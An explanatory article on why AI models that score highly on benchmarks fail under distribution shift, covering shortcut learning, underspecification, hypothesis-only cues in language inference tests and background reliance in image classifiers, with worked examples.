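# Brittle Benchmark Performance: Why High Scores Coexist with Failures When Context Changes

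## What a benchmark score measures, and what distribution shift is

Brittle benchmark performance is a recurring pattern in artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system scores very high on a standard test and then fails on cases that a person would consider similar. An image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, may recognise cows in a pasture but miss them on a beach. A chatbot may answer an exam question correctly but get it wrong once someone rewords it. Usually the high score and the failure are both real. The score is an average over one collection of cases, so it can stay high while the system does badly on a small part of that collection. If that part makes up a larger share of cases outside the test, the system will do worse there, even if the scoring is correct.

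### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers. Researchers sum up a model's results in one score, most often accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues trace the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that supported a levelling rod and gave a reference point for measuring heights. They also note that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a part in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

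AI research took up benchmarking because its funders could not tell whether it was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded very ambitious AI projects. In the late 1980s, DARPA switched to what became the Common Task Framework, in which researchers work on one concrete problem, build models with public data, and are scored on data they have not seen. Benchmarks still use this format, with the addition of a public leaderboard. On MNIST, a classic benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard it as solved. On ImageNet, a much harder contest with photographs in 1,000 categories, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

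A benchmark's organisers decide what counts as an error. The ImageNet contest accepted an answer if the right label was among the model's five guesses, so a model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would get full credit.

### What accuracy estimates

Developers train these models on inputs paired with correct answers, called training data, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Testing the model on the same examples would prove little, because a program that only memorized them would get a perfect score. So developers split a single large set of examples at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Researchers call this the holdout method.

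Test items look much like training items because the pile is split at random. This likeness is deliberate, because it lets the test score serve as a statistical estimate, much as a poll of a thousand voters estimates the vote of a country. The distribution behind the pile, p(x, y), describes how often each kind of input x occurs with each right answer y. The true accuracy of a model f on that distribution is the probability that f(x) = y for a new pair drawn from p. The test score estimates this probability with the fraction of test items that f gets right. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for a good estimate: the test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the items must be drawn independently from the same distribution; and there must be enough of them.

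The number of test items needed is easy to calculate. With n items and a true accuracy a, the standard error of the score is the square root of a(1 − a)/n. For a = 95%, that is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 items and 0.2 points with 10,000. It is harder to keep the test set independent of the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if researchers repeatedly consult the same test set and keep the best-scoring model, its test error will understate its true error, sometimes by a lot.

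The score also applies to a single trained model. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) distinguishes that model's error from the expected error of the method used to train it, which is an average over the choice of training examples and random settings during training. Two models trained with the same method can therefore have different scores.

When the conditions hold, accuracy is an estimate of average success over that one mix of cases, not over any subgroup of them or any other mix.

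### The same model on a different mix

Suppose a test consists of cow photographs. The cow stands on grass in 95% of them and somewhere else (a beach, a road, a barn) in the other 5%. The model gets 98% of the grass photos right and 40% of the others. Its score is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 93.1% + 2.0% = 95.1%.

A customer then uses the model on photos of which half show cows off the grass:

0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 40% = 49% + 20% = 69%.

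The model has not changed, and its error rates on grass and elsewhere are the same as before. Only the proportions of grass and non-grass examples have changed, and this raises the overall error rate from 4.9% to 31%, more than six times as high.

The customer could not have foreseen the failure from the 95.1% score, because very different models would earn that score on the same test. One such model would be right on every grass photo and only 2% of the rest, and its score would drop to 51% on the half-and-half mix. Another would be right on every off-grass photo and about 94.8% of the grass ones, and its score would rise to 97.4% on that mix.

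Anyone who sorts the test photos by background can make a better forecast by reweighting them to match the expected use. Each grass photo counts 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53 times, and each off-grass photo counts 0.50/0.05, or 10 times, which again gives 69%. The reweighted score is noisier, because a test of 1,000 photos has only 50 off the grass. The 40% accuracy on those photos has a standard error of about 7 points, and the 69% forecast has one of about 3.5, compared with less than 1 for the original score. If the test had contained no off-grass photos, no weighting could have supplied the missing accuracy. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), applies weights of this sort to training data and likewise requires every case that occurs in use to have had some chance of appearing in that data.

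### Distribution shift and its kinds

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in a model's training or test data and the mix it meets later. The data come from a distribution p(x, y), and the later cases come from a different distribution, q(x, y). In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on cases like the training data, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on cases from a different mix. If the model's training photos had the same backgrounds as the test, its in-distribution accuracy is 95.1% and its shifted accuracy is 69%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies this pattern, in which the same groups appear in new proportions, as sub-population shift.

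The standard classification goes by which part of the distribution moves.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The example in *Environment and Distribution Shift* is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons, where the right answer for a cat is still "cat". The cow photos are another example, since the right answer is still "cow" when the cow is on a beach.

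In *label shift*, how often each answer occurs changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Flu causes the same fever and cough in January as in July, but far more patients have it in January. Suppose these symptoms appear in 80% of people with flu and 10% of other patients. If 30% of patients have flu in January and 2% in July, a patient with the symptoms has a 77% chance of having flu in January but only a 14% chance in July. A program that answers "flu" whenever it sees those symptoms would therefore usually be right in January, but that same answer would usually be wrong in July.

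*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and answer. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a system that learned one region's usual word will give the wrong name for the same drink in another. Because the old answers are no longer right, in a drastic case the only remedy may be to collect new ones and train again.

No model can withstand every shift. The same chapter gives an example in which the pictures stay the same, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. No model could detect that change from the pictures. So it makes little sense to call a model robust without saying what kind of change it is robust to. Robustness is how well correct performance holds up under a stated kind of change, and brittleness is the lack of robustness.

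### Natural shift, corruption and attack

Shifts also differ in where they come from, which affects how worrying a failure is. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use "natural" only for test sets of unmodified images. Benjamin Recht and colleagues made one such set by following the collection procedure for ImageNet's original test set as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, a drop Recht's group attributed to subtle differences in how the images were collected. If a careful attempt to repeat a test produces a shift that large, ordinary use will probably produce one too.

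Artificial corruption damages existing images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photos, including fog, snow, motion blur and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. They define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over such damage, which is intended to represent what cameras encounter in the world.

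A deliberate attack, or adversarial example, is also a small change to an image, but someone has computed it to fool a particular classifier. The measure is then accuracy under the worst change δ whose size stays below some small limit b, instead of average accuracy. A successful attack proves that an input the classifier gets wrong exists close to one it gets right. This matters a great deal where somebody has a motive to search for such inputs, but it is weak evidence about how often an ordinary user will encounter errors.

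Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured the stability of a model's answers. They made sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photo slides, tilts or brightens by tiny steps, and counted how often the model's answer changed from one frame to the next. Stability differs from accuracy because the count doesn't use the correct labels, so a model that gives the same wrong answer for every frame still counts as stable.

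Robustness to one source of shift doesn't establish robustness to another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Those models date from 2020, but it is still true that good performance on images with synthetic fog doesn't show that a classifier will perform well on a new photographer's images.

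### From a score to an ability

Computer vision researchers have long worried about the gap between test and use. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained car classifiers on each of six popular image collections and tested them on the others. Average precision, which measures how well a program ranks true cars above everything else, fell from 53.4% on the home collection to 27.5% on the others. Benchmark scores have risen a long way since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading systems at or above the human baseline on ImageNet and on the language tests SuperGLUE and MMLU. It also records a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of practical computer tasks, which is within 6 points of human performance. AI systems have also achieved results outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*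 (2026), published in November, reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

To get from a high score to the conclusion that a model can be trusted with a task, one needs four premises:

1. The score is accurate for the test's own mix of cases.
2. The test's mix resembles the mix in use.
3. The model answers the items by means that carry over to new cases.
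4. The failures that remain are few enough and cheap enough for the purpose.

Freiesleben and Zezulka build a comparable chain from validity theory, the branch of psychology that studies which inferences test scores justify. The chain's steps are generalisation (the score holds for new items from the same source), extrapolation to other datasets, conceptualisation of the task, and finally a decision. They borrow the image of a bridge to show that one failed step can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound.

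The premise that the score itself is accurate is usually the best supported. Test-set leakage (benchmark items appearing in the training data), repeated use of one test set, and doubtful answer keys can all weaken it. By one estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. But statistical theory covers this step, and they judge the premise well supported for ImageNet. The evidence on brittleness bears mainly on the other three premises.

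A model can score well on test data that differ from real use by relying on cues that won't hold there. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up's failed attempt to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was harder to get than blood from sick patients, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it could have done so by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. These are shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the data but aren't what the task is about. A held-out test from the same samples would have had the same flaw, so the classifier would have scored almost perfectly on it too, even though those differences would mostly vanish among real patients.

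A classifier can stay accurate on new data either because its method still works there or because the data resemble the benchmark. A cow classifier that works equally well on any background loses no accuracy when the backgrounds change, while one that relies on grass loses little as long as the cows are still on grass. Accuracy drops when the mix of backgrounds changes and the method doesn't work on the new mix, so a classifier can score high for years without anyone noticing that it relies on grass.

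Whether the premise about the harm from mistakes holds depends on how the classifier is used, not on statistics. At 95.1% accuracy, the cow classifier makes 49 mistakes in a thousand photos. That is fine for sorting a holiday album, but not for a vehicle that has to brake for cattle. For the vehicle, the 40% accuracy on roads and beaches, the worst group, matters more than the average.

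## Shortcuts: cues that work on the test and fail elsewhere

The cow classifier that relies on grass uses a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) applies the word both to the cue and to the whole decision rule. Such a rule does well on standard benchmarks but does not transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a simple example, a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, a star sat in the top right or bottom left, and a moon in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that kept this arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the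 moons were smaller. A person would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the cue to use.

Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

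### What is and isn't a shortcut

Shortcuts differ from overfitting and memorisation because they work on new items, as long as those items are made in the same way as the old ones. An overfitted model relies on accidental features of its training examples, so it does badly even on new examples from the same source, and an ordinary held-out test reveals the problem. Memorising test items, which is possible when the test set leaks, gives a high score on those items but doesn't help with new ones.

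| What the model has learned | Score on the benchmark | New items made the same way | Items made differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents of the training examples | low | low | low |
| The test items themselves | high | low | low |
| A shortcut | high | high | low |
| The intended rule | high | high | high |

The table describes pure cases, though real models mix them. It suggests testing models on new items written in the style of an old benchmark. A score that came from memory should drop on the new items, but one that came from a shortcut should not.

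Shortcuts are hard to distinguish from the sensible use of context. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) roughly define a correlation as spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. By this criterion, whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the conditions of use as well as on the model. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), there is still no formal definition that everyone accepts.

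### Why training favours shortcuts

Any cue that reduces a model's errors on the training examples is useful during training. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, where the cue can come from the animal or from the ground under it. Some invented numbers show how severe the problem can be.

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common. The model's reading of body shape points to the right animal in 80% of photos, and the background does so in 95%. The two cues err independently, for cows and camels alike. There are then four kinds of photo:

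| Shape points to | Background points to | Share of photos |
|---|---|---|
| the right animal | the right animal | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |
| the wrong animal | the right animal | 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% |
| the right animal | the wrong animal | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% |
| the wrong animal | the wrong animal | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% |

The cues disagree in 23% of the photos. The background indicates the right answer in 19% of all photos and shape does in the other 4%, so the best rule using these two cues follows the background whenever they disagree. When the cues agree, the rule gives their shared answer, which is correct in another 76% of photos, for a total of 76% + 19% = 95%. Because this rule always gives the background's answer, a model that ignored the animal and used only the background would score just as well.

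If someone then shuffles the backgrounds so that a cow is as likely to be on sand as on grass, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. A rule based on shape would have scored 80% both before and after. By learning the background rule instead, the model gained 15 points on the benchmark and lost 30 after the shuffle. The resulting model is very brittle, but it is the best one available by the only measure that training used.

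Now suppose the model learns to read shape with 98% accuracy, perhaps because it is larger or has seen more animals. Shape is right and background wrong in 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of photos, while background is right and shape wrong in 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%, so the best rule follows shape. It scores 98% both on the benchmark and with random backgrounds. The benchmark score rises by 3 points and the random-background score by 48, although nobody changed the training data to discourage the use of grass.

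The switch happens abruptly when shape accuracy passes 95% because each cue in this example is equally reliable in every photo. Real photos differ in how clearly they show the animal. If half are clear enough for 98% shape accuracy and the other half for only 62%, the average is still 80%. A model that can tell the two halves apart does best by using shape in the clear photos and background in the poor ones. It scores 96.5% on the benchmark and 74% with random backgrounds. The gap between these scores closes gradually as the model becomes able to recognize shape in more of the photos.

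A better reading of the real cue can remove brittleness, but it doesn't always. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that a standard training method can produce a model that relies on a shortcut even when the real cue is perfect. Each example in their data had 300 numbers. One always gave the right answer. Another, ten times as large, agreed with the right answer in 90% of the training examples, and the remaining 298 were noise. A simple linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right. When it was tested on data in which the large number agreed with the answer only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

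The model relied on the unreliable cue because of how it was trained. Many rules can fit the same training examples, and in a linear model the usual training method tends towards the one that gets every example right by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. The unreliable cue was a large number, so it needed only a small weight. It pointed the wrong way on 10% of the examples, and the model fitted those through their noise, in effect memorising them. On new examples of that kind, the model was right only about 30% of the time, against about 90% where the shortcut held. If new examples came in the same mix as the training data, the model would still get a respectable score of about 84%.

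This toy model has a deliberately oversized shortcut and doesn't show how often real systems behave this way. But models favour easy cues elsewhere too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls the ease with which a model can extract a cue its "availability", and reports that models can rely on a more available cue even when another predicts the answer better. Changing the size, colour or fineness of detail of a background changed how readily models came to depend on it. Puli and colleagues also reduced dependence on shortcuts by changing the training objective to reward similar margins on all examples. In the calculation, a better real cue removes the brittleness, but this holds only if training leads the model to use that cue.

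### When held-out data cannot decide between models

In the calculation, the background rule scores higher on the benchmark. Sometimes the two rules tie. If every cow in the data stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and the model can read both cues perfectly, then a shape rule and a background rule both score 100%. Chance in training may then determine which rule the model learns.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the best model for the training data has to use a misleading cue, as in the 80% and 95% example. Two training runs should produce the same defect under a structural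 conflict but can produce different ones when the procedure is underspecified.

One of the paper's examples comes from epidemiology and involves no neural network. In a standard epidemic model, a disease spreads at a rate β per day and an infected person stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early data. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Their early curves are identical, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. More early data would not settle which forecast is right.

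In their experiment on image classifiers, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They varied only the random seed, which fixes chance details such as the network's starting values. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary ImageNet photos, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on the most severe corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection. On heavily pixelated photos, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times the spread on clean photos. A copy's accuracy on clean photos did not reliably predict its accuracy on the damaged ones.

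The spread was smaller on some tests, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points for changes in brightness and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The copies had similar average scores on ObjectNet but made different errors. Any two gave different answers for 51% of its photos on average, compared with 25% for ImageNet photos of the same kinds of object.

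Underspecification can explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy on pixelated photos. All 50 copies did terribly on them, and the fall from about 76% to about 20% is far larger than the differences among the copies. Choosing the best seed would have recovered a few points at most. The shared part of the fall must come from something the copies have in common, such as their training photos or their design.

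A few points may still matter to a hospital. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten versions of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions' results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were fewer of these images (287 against 3,712), but a statistical check suggested that this did not fully explain the greater variation. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that, in medical imaging research, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to show that one method beats another.

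### Guessing from half the question

Text benchmarks also contain shortcuts, and researchers found some of the clearest in tests of natural language inference. In these tests, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral). Researchers built two large benchmarks for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by giving premises to paid online workers and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

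The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI had habits that often gave away the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always picking the most common label would have scored about 35%. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were strong signs of a contradiction, since the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Vague words like "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or purpose that the premise didn't mention. Even "cat" was a clue to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos described in SNLI's premises showed dogs.

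To test whether better models also exploit these habits, the researchers split each test into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. It was evidently using the cues, or something correlated with them. But its score on the hard items was still more than twice what guessing would give, so it had learned a good deal besides the cues.

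The problem remains when a language model, rather than a person, writes the items. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI. The classifier scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items that GPT-4 wrote.

Another kind of shortcut uses both sentences but ignores how the words fit together. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This shortcut correctly says that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MultiNLI training data, the researchers counted 2,158 examples where the shortcut gave the right answer and 261 where it gave the wrong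 one, so a model following it would be right 89% of the time it applied.

To find out, they built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of the same guess, which is right for half of the pairs. Four models with high MultiNLI scores were almost always correct on that half, but mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where chance was 50%. One of the four was BERT, a language model used in many text classifiers of the time. It got every pair wrong in which the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

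How badly BERT fails on sentences with swapped subjects and objects varies between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the last layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores on the swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Most of that range is poor for such easy sentences, but it shows that the same training data can produce a model that pays some attention to word order, and that such a model can't be identified from its MultiNLI score.

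### What survives when the nouns are gone

BERT is now old, and large language models usually answer such questions without being trained specifically on the benchmark, though they may have seen its items in their web training data. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) tested eight of these models on corrupted versions of the test sentences. It deleted all the nouns, deleted all the verbs, shuffled the words, or removed the premise, among other changes, and measured how much of each model's performance remained.

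One SNLI hypothesis shows how a model could still answer correctly after the nouns are removed. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. Without nouns, it reads "A is not taking for any of her". A person could hardly say what that means, but it still contains the word "not", which hints that the answer is "contradiction".

Because models start from different scores, the study measures retention, the share of above-chance performance that remains:

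R = 100 × (corrupted score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that the researchers trained on MultiNLI for comparison, fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns, so it retained 72% of its above-chance accuracy (39.5 of 54.5 points). For most of the large models, the researchers also corrected for a tendency to give almost every garbled input the same answer. This correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retention on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

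Every system that answered directly retained between 36% and 72% of its performance on MultiNLI when nouns were removed. On ANLI, whose writers composed hypotheses to fool strong models, the same systems retained only 14% to 29%. Model size made little difference.

Memorization was an obvious possible explanation, since MultiNLI is old and widely copied. The researchers searched the public training data of the OLMo family of models for exact 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found the premises of only 21% of MultiNLI items, but more than 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, where retention was low. Items whose premises appeared in the training data also held up no better than the rest. The search would have missed paraphrases, and the training data of most of the other models are secret, so these checks alone could not rule out memorization.

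The stronger evidence comes from 368 new items, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that weren't among the eight tested wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. Of these items, 168 imitated MultiNLI's style, 148 avoided its best-known cues, and 52 paired sentences from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models retained more on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on those that avoided the cues (37% to 57%). The researchers then kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "never" and the other small words that carry the cues. The order reversed in all seven models they tested this way, with 42% to 59% retained on the MultiNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on those that avoided the cues. Because the items were new, memory of them can't explain these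 results.

The two sets differ in more than their cues. For example, the cue-free hypotheses are longer, and most items had only one volunteer to check them. The reversal makes length an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but a larger set would give firmer figures. The new items also don't rule out that memorization affected the results on MultiNLI itself. Models that the researchers accessed through a company's servers didn't show the expected advantage on MultiNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave open why.

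A corrupted test also can't show what a model relies on when the sentence is intact. Given a sentence without nouns, a model has to use whatever words remain. On the intact items without the familiar cues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, so they can draw these inferences without those cues. The study is therefore good evidence that MultiNLI rewards a shortcut, but much weaker evidence that a capable model needs it.

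The selection of models matters too. The only OpenAI model among the eight is GPT-4o, from 2024, and none comes from Anthropic or Google. Seven of the eight answered without reasoning first. The exception, Grok 4.7, retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI (38% and 43%), though on only 400 items per task. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) gives another reason to treat reasoning models separately. It tested whether models follow the grammar of nested sentences or fall back on what sounds plausible. When a Claude model reasoned before answering, its accuracy on hard questions about complex sentences rose from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible sentences and from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible ones.

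### When a cue is knowledge

One can object that a cue which really predicts the answer is knowledge, and that a model is right to use it, since cows do live on grass. People use backgrounds too, and Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, point out that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred. They also found that a model they trained on random backgrounds coped well with changes of scene but was less accurate on ordinary photos. Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about text. The word "animal" suggests entailment partly because a dog really is an animal, and removing every easy item would remove that fact too.

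The objection is right when the cue will stay reliable enough in use. For example, a farmer whose cameras all overlook pasture has little reason to worry about errors on beach photos. In the original calculation, where the shape rule scores 80%, the background rule is the better choice if the background indicates the right animal in more than 80% of the photos the model is used on. If a share q of those photos resembles the benchmark and the rest have random backgrounds, the background rule scores 0.95q + 0.50(1 − q), which exceeds 80% when q is above two thirds.

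Even when the background rule has the higher average accuracy, it misclassifies every cow on sand, while the shape rule gets 80% of them right.

Even a cue that carries real information is a problem if it will be missing where people need the model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink was informative in the training photos because a doctor had already judged the spot, but a classifier meant to help with that judgement will see the spot before anyone has marked it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Doctors also take local rates into account, but the detector had learned little about pneumonia itself and performed surprisingly poorly on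 scans from new hospitals.

Researchers can sometimes spot an unstable cue before it fails. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest keeping data from different sources separate instead of shuffling it together. If cows are in green pastures in 80% of the photos from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cow and pasture varies, and a model meant for a third country shouldn't rely on it. This only works if the strength of the link differs between sources. If ten hospitals all marked suspicious spots with ink, the ink would look like a reliable cue.

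Whether a model is taking a shortcut also depends on what the test is for. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave five of their models yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question. Without the passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, and the researchers found no sign of hypothesis-style cues or memorised items. The models had most likely learned the biology in training. Relying on that knowledge is the right approach when someone wants a medical fact, but it is a shortcut when they want to know what a particular new trial found, and it will fail when the trial contradicts what the model learned.

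## Image classifiers when the background changes

The standard example of a background failure, a cow on a beach, comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery, Van Horn and Perona. They gave photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial service that tags images. For cows in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture of a cow, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

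A few photographs aren't enough to establish how often this happens, and a beach photo may differ from a pasture photo in other ways, such as how far away the cow stands. Beery and colleagues therefore used pictures from camera traps, which biologists fix in place to monitor wildlife. Heat or motion triggers the shutter, so no photographer chooses the moment or the framing. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, so a classifier can be tested on the same species against backgrounds that were not in its training data.

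The researchers used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained on even-day photos from ten sites and tested on odd-day photos from the same sites. They also tested on photos from nine new sites and used the remaining site for tuning. They alternated days because splitting the data at a single date would have introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and animals. In-distribution accuracy is measured at the ten familiar sites, and shifted accuracy at the nine new ones.

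| What the classifier received | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| A crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it cut the gap in error rate between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11. This is consistent with the classifier having associated animals with particular backgrounds. But even with crops, the error rate was more than twice as high at new sites as at familiar ones. Crops still contain some scenery, and the sites also differed in viewpoint, lighting and camera type, with some cameras using infrared light at night and others a white flash. The overall mix of species was similar at the two groups of sites, so Beery and colleagues doubted that it explained the gap.

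Adding more photos from the training sites barely improved accuracy at new sites, which was 83.0% with half of the available crops from each training site and 83.4% with all of them. Finding an animal worked much better at new sites than identifying it. Detectors trained to draw a box around any animal in the picture had an average precision of about 85% at both familiar and new sites when they could use the whole burst of frames from one trigger.

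Beery and colleagues used photos from one region so that only the sites would change. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the same data with camera-trap photos from the African savanna to study a change of continent.

### Cutting out the object

Xiao and colleagues edited ImageNet photos to separate the effect of the background from everything else that changes between sites. They grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, and kept photos in which annotators had drawn exactly one box around an object. A program called GrabCut traced the object's outline. They made object-free backgrounds by removing everything inside the box and filling the picture with copies of a strip from outside it. Finally, they pasted each object onto a background from another photo.

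They made one test set in which the new background came from the same class as the object, so that a dog stood in a scene from another dog photo. In a second set, the background came from a class chosen at random. Their measure is

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds.

Comparing the random backgrounds with the original photos would have been simpler but misleading, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene. Both pasted sets have these flaws, so they largely cancel in the subtraction. The results for two networks trained on ImageNet show how much this matters:

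| Test images | MobileNet (small) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 91.0% | 96.2% |
| Object on a same-class background | 69.7% | 82.3% |
| Object on a random-class background | 56.1% | 76.3% |
| Background gap | 13.6 points | 6.0 points |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell 19.9 points between the original photos and those with random backgrounds. It lost nearly 14 of those points when the object was moved to another scene of the right kind, a step that includes the damage from editing. The other 6 points came from switching to a scene of the wrong kind. Attributing the whole drop to misleading backgrounds would overstate their effect about threefold.

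The five ImageNet networks had gaps between 6 and 14 points, while networks trained only on the nine broad classes had gaps between 13 and 22. Xiao and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's finer categories or larger size caused the difference, but neither explained much of it when tested separately.

Backgrounds carry a lot of information about the object. Networks trained only on pictures without objects reached about 40% to 50% accuracy on the original photos, where guessing gives 11%. A background can also override an object that is plainly visible. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure and doesn't measure how often a randomly chosen background would have that effect. Still, some single backgrounds misled the network on many objects. One taken from an insect photo made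 it classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

The researchers also counted how often a network needed the background in ordinary photos. The network classified about 35% of the test images correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. The original background misled it on only about 3%, which it got right on a random background but wrong in the original photo. The 35% figure probably overstates how often the network needed the background, since some of those errors must come from bad cut-outs or from the new background misleading it. Even so, the background helped far more often than it hurt on photos like those in the benchmark, so an ordinary ImageNet score rewards reliance on the background and almost never penalises it.

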